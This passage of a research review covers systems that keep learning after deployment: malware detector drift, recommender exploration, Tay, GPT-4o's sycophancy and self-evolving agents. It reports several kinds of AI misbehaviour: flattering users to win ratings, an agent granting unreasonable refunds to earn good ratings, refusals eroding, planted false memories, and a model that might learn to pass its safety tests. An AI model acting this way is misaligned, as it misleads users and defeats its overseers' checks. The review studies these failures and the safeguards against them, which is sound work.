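Delayed labels also limit what an alarm can detect. A test such as CUSUM could monitor the detector's error rate directly, but only once the true labels arrive. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes error-based alarms as the most common kind, but of limited use against malware for this reason. Feature-based alarms respond immediately, but they detect a change in $P(x)$, while the errors may come from a change in $P(y\mid x)$. They can therefore sound when a harmless Android update changes every app, and stay silent when attackers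 adopt features already common in harmless apps.

### Attackers who keep changing their methods

Malware detectors appear to become less accurate and easier to evade as they age. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* tested classifiers on Android apps from 2008 to 2020, both unaltered and with small deliberate changes to their features. Accuracy fell on both versions as the gap between the training and test years grew. Retraining on all the data up to each year reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it. The study changed lists of features rather than working apps, so it doesn't show how easily a malware author could make the same changes.

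Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied attackers who deliberately vary their methods. They argue that retraining works well against attackers who change gradually or predictably, because each update also prepares the detector for what comes next. Attackers who coordinate can instead choose methods that have little in common, so learning to resist one gives little protection against another.

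In one simulation, several attacking programs learned to evade a classifier of network traffic and were rewarded for differing from one another. After each attack, a defending program chose how to update the classifier. In one set of runs with four attackers, the classifier's accuracy after successive attacks was 89, 35, 7 and 4 per cent, and retraining brought it back to between 88 and 98 per cent each time. On a mixture of normal, malicious and altered traffic, accuracy after the attacks was 84, 60, 56 and 45 per cent.

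The classifier recovered from every attack it had seen but was not ready for the next one, much like the Go program KataGo after each patch. It is unclear how much of this would happen in a real network. All the results come from simulations on one dataset from 2017. The simulated attackers changed numerical descriptions of network packets, and the experiment did not check whether the altered traffic would still have worked as an attack. They could also train on the classifier's decisions, which real attackers may not see as freely.

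The experiment is also weak evidence that variety was the cause. Rivas and Piplai compare an average accuracy of 35 per cent after an attack with about 68 per cent in their earlier work, but the two studies may have differed in other ways. A better comparison would use equally strong attackers that were not rewarded for being different. When the simulation allowed only very small changes to the traffic, the attacks were generally weaker and their effects less regular.

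### When a new version breaks what worked before

Retraining can make a detector better on average and still cause new mistakes. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 old malware samples before and after an update, and the updated version catches 60 that it used to miss but misses 40 that it used to catch. Its detection rate rises by 2 percentage points, yet customers lose protection against 40 known threats. Ghiani and colleagues call this "security regression". It differs from catastrophic forgetting, which is measured only as a net loss and would be negative here because the detector catches 20 more samples overall.

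In tests of several methods of updating Android malware detectors without retraining on all past data, as much as 3 to 6 per cent of previously detected malware escaped after an update. This matters because attackers often reuse old malware with slight changes. Antivirus programs also store signatures of known files, but a signature may no longer match after even a small change to the file.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective for departing from the old detector's outputs:

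$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i\,\big\|f(x_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training error, $f$ is the new detector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $w_i$ is larger for samples that the old detector classified correctly, so the new detector is freer to change where the old one was wrong. The penalty is similar to the one in elastic weight consolidation, but it protects a network's answers rather than its weights. Adding it roughly halved the number of regressions, and in most cases the detectors remained about as good at finding malware.

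*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found the same problem in image classifiers trained to resist manipulated inputs. An update could improve their average accuracy and robustness but still make them misclassify some images they had previously classified correctly.

### Trading accuracy for consistency

A retrained model can also rely on different inputs when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a hospital uses two blood tests to predict a patient's risk of dying, and the test results nearly always rise and fall together. One version of the model might give the tests weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next 0.1 and 0.9. The two versions would make almost identical predictions, but a doctor who had learned to watch the first test would now see the model relying mostly on the second.

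Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, propose to give up a little accuracy to avoid such changes. They divide the data into batches by date and train a sequence of models $f_1,\dots,f_B$, where each model uses all the data up to its date. Among all sequences that are accurate enough, they choose the one that changes least:

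$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_B}\;\sum_{b=1}^{B-1}d(f_b,f_{b+1})\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_b(f_b)\le(1+\alpha)\min_f L_b(f)\ \text{ for every } b.$$

$L_b$ is the prediction error on the data up to date $b$, and $\alpha$ is the extra error the operator will accept. The distance $d$ can measure changes in the model's weights, in the importance it gives each feature, or in its predictions. For the two blood tests, the squared distance between the weights is $0.8^2+0.8^2=1.28$. If weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are accurate enough in both periods, the hospital can use them throughout, and the distance is zero.

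Bertsimas and colleagues tested this method on medical, image and language data with several kinds of model, and used it to predict mortality at a large US hospital. On average, the models became 30 per cent more stable and lost 2 per cent of their predictive power. The method also limits error, so the model has to change if new data make its old weights too inaccurate.

An operator of a malware detector should be more careful with this trade-off, because the constraint applies to average error. Suppose the best possible detector has an error rate of 5 per cent and the operator sets $\alpha$ to 0.02, which allows 5.1 per cent. If a new malware family makes up 0.1 per cent of the samples, a detector that misses all of it can still meet that limit, and it may also be the one that changes least from the previous version. A separate limit on missed malware from recent families would prevent this,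 but the operator would first need labels for those families.

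## What happens when deployed systems learn from their users?

Correct labels for a malware detector may take months to arrive, but a video app can record within seconds whether a user watched a clip to the end. Large recommender systems benefit from such feedback, and they benefit more in the long run if they explore by sometimes showing items whose appeal is uncertain. But users can also set out to make a system misbehave, or reward behaviour that the operator doesn't want. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within about a day of its launch in 2016, and OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

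### How much does a recommender gain by exploring?

A recommender that always shows the videos with the best predicted response rarely shows new ones, because they have no record. Without viewers, they never build one up. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured what a short-video platform with billions of users gains by showing new videos more often.

An ordinary A/B test, which shows two random groups of users different versions of the system, hides most of the gain from exploration. Both groups choose from the same videos, so if exploration in one group helps a new video find an audience, the system starts recommending it to the other group too. But only the exploring group sees more videos that the system knows little about. Su and colleagues write that this often reduces engagement at first, though they give no figure for the loss.

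They therefore split the videos as well as the users. In a test of this kind, 5 per cent of users might see only one 5 per cent of the videos, while another 5 per cent of users see only a different 5 per cent. One arm reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, and the other did not. To avoid counting the free exposure as success, Su and colleagues stopped boosting a video once it had received a set number of positive interactions, and counted only those that came afterwards. Exploration increased the number of videos that passed each of these thresholds:

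| Positive interactions after the boost | Period | Increase in the number of videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

Exploration thus found future hits as well as videos with a small audience.

To connect this with users' satisfaction, Su and colleagues hid from each user a random share of all videos for four weeks. They counted "satisfied daily active users", people whose activity that day suggested they would report being satisfied in a survey. The number fell, and it fell further over time and when more videos were hidden. They infer that adding discoverable videos would raise the number, though they acknowledge that the benefit may level off. The inference is plausible, but losing familiar videos may reduce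 satisfaction more than gaining the same number of new ones increases it.

In another experiment, they isolated what the system learned by training one ranking model on data from exploring traffic and another on data from ordinary traffic, then running both without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and the gap was still growing after three months.

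Early losses are not inevitable. Su and colleagues also ran an ordinary A/B test of a ranking system that used Thompson sampling to give videos with uncertain predictions a chance of being shown. Over six weeks, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also increased.

Splitting the videos can also affect the results, because it leaves each arm with a smaller catalogue. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test in which every arm used the same recommender but some had fewer creators to draw on. In those arms, completed views of new or little-known posts were 19 per cent lower. Su and colleagues' comparison is still fair, because both arms had equally small catalogues, but the percentages might differ on the full platform.

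### Newer results from Pinterest

In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the value of new content at Pinterest by comparing two groups of users, without splitting the catalogue between them. One group saw only items that already existed when the test began. The other also saw new items, but Pinterest removed an equal number of items at random so that both groups had the same number to choose from. The researchers report that gains in user retention eventually outweighed the short-term losses from exploring new content.

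In 2025, access to new content raised the number of successful shopping sessions on Pinterest by 18.5 per cent. This was reportedly 5.3 times the gain for other sessions in North America and 8.3 times the gain for other sessions elsewhere, which implies gains of about 3.5 and 2.2 per cent. These figures overstate the value of exploration, because even a recommender that never explored would show some new items. Pinterest had also corrected its prediction models, which had underrated new content.

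The exploration rule resembles UCB. An item that users have seen $n$ times receives a bonus of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ how fast it shrinks. On one part of the site, this raised engagement with new content by about 3 per cent, and a more elaborate version added about 6 per cent. Unlike UCB's bonus, it doesn't grow with neglect, so it does nothing for an old item that has become interesting again. Pinterest also limited how much overall engagement each change could cost, much as conservative bandit rules do.

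### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Exploration can also teach a recommender something its operator didn't intend. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for a week in 2022. Between one and five in the morning, the platform boosted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep in the rankings for a random 10 per cent of users. It stopped after each user had received one reminder, a small part of a typical feed of about 400 videos a day.

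During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in this group than in the control group, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6 per cent higher. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had previously shown some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The reminders acted as forced exploration, and the recommender then changed what it showed these users.

The change in the mix of recommended videos after the campaign supports this explanation, but other results fit less well. Over the next eight weeks, the share of celebrity content was only 0.58 per cent higher than in the control group, compared with 3.89 per cent for games. The increase in late-night use is also surprisingly large. The campaign raised the proportion of users who received a reminder from about 2 to 18 per cent, so those additional users would have had to nearly double their late-night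 use to account for it. Random assignment provides good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain.

### How users steered Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its replies to each person. Within a day, users had it posting racist and sexist messages.

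According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), users could make Tay post any text by writing "repeat after me" before it. A program can do this without learning, so those posts don't show that users had changed Tay's model. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay went on to produce offensive messages of its own, which could reflect learning.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. The oversight did more damage because Tay posted so quickly. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account. Even spread over a full day, that is more than one a second, too many for employees to check before they appeared.

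Corruption-robust bandit algorithms would offer little protection in a case like that of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. Their guarantees are useful only if false feedback is limited, but anyone on Twitter could send Tay as many messages as they liked. Microsoft reversed the damage by taking Tay offline, and apologised on 25 March.

### How ChatGPT became sycophantic

OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, partly on feedback from users, much as a security company retrains a malware detector. OpenAI ran several checks before releasing the new version. GPT-4o didn't update its weights while people talked to it, so users influenced it through a training process that OpenAI controlled.

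OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

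A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight $w$ and users' ratings have weight $1-w$, the honest answer scores higher only if

$$0.8w+0.5(1-w)>0.6w+0.9(1-w),$$

which requires $w$ to be above two thirds. Suppose three changes each move 12 per cent of the weight from the main signal to users' ratings. Any one or two of them leave the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead. A developer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

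The model generally did well in OpenAI's tests before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a weak check on a model trained to please users, since OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

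Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for model behaviour had a section against sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy, to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try new versions first.

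### Agents that learn from their own notes

Many language-model agents now keep notes between sessions, such as past solutions, users' preferences and reusable procedures. These notes become part of later prompts. SE-Agent, for example, turns its past attempts into strategies for new tasks and does well on a standard test of software problems. Other agents revise the sequence of steps they follow, and several studies report that this improves performance.

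Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured what such learning does to safety. They let SE-Agent collect strategies from ordinary programming tasks and then asked it to write harmful code. In a separate experiment, they did the same with an agent that had revised its workflow. They also tried adding an instruction about safety or about how to treat memories:

| | Before learning | After learning | With the added instruction |
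| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with revised workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with revised workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The revised workflow generated three answers and chose the best. This looked harmless, but the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, which for a harmful request were often the most dangerous. The result for memory is harder to interpret. The agent's prompt contained no strategies before learning, so adding any long text about programming may have caused part of the drop in refusals.

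Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. A few rounds earlier, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single run, but it shows that one experience can have a large effect. Unlike a bandit learner, which averages each reward with many others, an agent may generalise from a single success.

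Harmless notes in an agent's memory can also lead to mistakes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that processed two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, summarised them as a range, and later promised a third employee £20,000. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that stored preferences, such as impatience or a dislike of spending, changed how agents used tools where those preferences didn't apply. On a benchmark designed to provoke this, the rate of worse tool settings was between 38 and 83 per cent across eight models, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories.

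An agent can also become too stable this way. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a clumsy workaround as its standard method and never looks for a better one. It is uncertain how quickly drift builds up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which behaviour changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

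According to *DriftGuard* (2026), attackers can plant false memories in an agent through a single use of a tool or through web pages that the agent reads, and some of these memories have no effect until a later session. The paper cites research that reports high success rates against leading agents. Such an attack may be harder to notice than the one on Tay, because the agent's first harmful action can come long after the attacker has gone.

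### Does a safety evaluation expire?

Safety evaluators normally test the same fixed model that users receive. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that this stops being true once a model updates its weights during use. After six months, the evaluators' report would no longer describe the model in use.

The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns to satisfy them, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who use it for their work. Catastrophic forgetting could erase its safety training.

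Shao and colleagues found some evidence for this mechanism in models with 7 billion parameters that trained on programming tasks they had generated themselves. The models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

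The Oxford article says that the most advanced models do not yet learn this way at scale and may not for some time. It also excludes memory from its argument, because an operator can delete a harmful document much more easily than a harmful pattern in the weights. But SE-Agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points with its weights unchanged. So an evaluation of an agent with an empty memory can also become outdated, even if the problem is easier to fix.

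A changed model isn't necessarily less safe, and an old evaluation still provides some evidence about a model that has changed only slightly. How long the evaluation remains useful depends on how fast the model's behaviour changes.

### Which safeguards have worked?

An obvious reply is to repeat the evaluation. The Oxford article objects that a model that learns from every interaction may learn to pass the tests. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy and discarding it afterwards. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did something similar with memory. They saved an agent's memory after $\ell$ interactions and ran the same $n$ test requests on it without letting the agent store anything new. They then calculated

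$$q(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U(x_i,\ell),$$

where $U(x_i,\ell)$ is 1 if the agent responds unsafely to request $x_i$ with the memory, responds safely without it, and takes the unsafe content from its notes.

The comparison without memory is essential for isolating memory's effect. When an agent processed 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then heading for collapse, violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails became more sensitive. On the fixed requests, violations due to memory tended to rise as the memory grew. Repeated evaluation can therefore detect this kind of drift, at least in research settings.

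Small changes are harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 test requests a week and raises an alarm at ten or more failures. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the evaluator will raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of weeks. If the rate doubles to 2 per cent, the test will miss the change in nearly half of weeks. Using 5,000 requests would make the two rates easy to tell apart, but adding requests doesn't help if none of them tests for the problem, as happened with GPT-4o.

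Freezing the weights and resetting the memory also works in a limited sense. In Shao and colleagues' tests with handwritten memories, all seven models behaved safely when the memories were absent. But a full reset also erases the useful things the agent has learned, and it can't undo emails already sent or refunds already paid. Deleting only the harmful notes would preserve more of what it learned, but the operator has to find them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the agent answers, and it caught 97 to 98 per cent of the dangerous cases in their tests. An operator would also need to know how many harmless requests the monitor would interrupt.

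Rollback has the clearest record in deployment. OpenAI restored GPT-4o's previous behaviour in about a day because it still had the old version. But an operator has to roll back everything the system has learned, including its memory. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the platform switched off the boost after a week, but late-night use stayed higher for at least eight more weeks.

Staged release limits how many people a bad version can affect, but it works only if someone measures the right thing before the next stage. OpenAI's small trial didn't stop the April update. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a 1 per cent trial would have exposed 5 million people. Short trials can also lead developers to reject good changes. Su and colleagues found that such trials often make useful exploration look worthless or harmful. Longer trials would help detect benefits and harms that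 appear slowly, but a model that pleases its users could still pass if their approval is the main test.

The Oxford article proposes further safeguards, such as limiting how far a model may drift before evaluators retest it, or separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. It does not describe any of these as fully developed. A drift limit would need a measure that reflects dangerous changes in behaviour, and these can start small, as the customer service agent's collapse did with a single refund.
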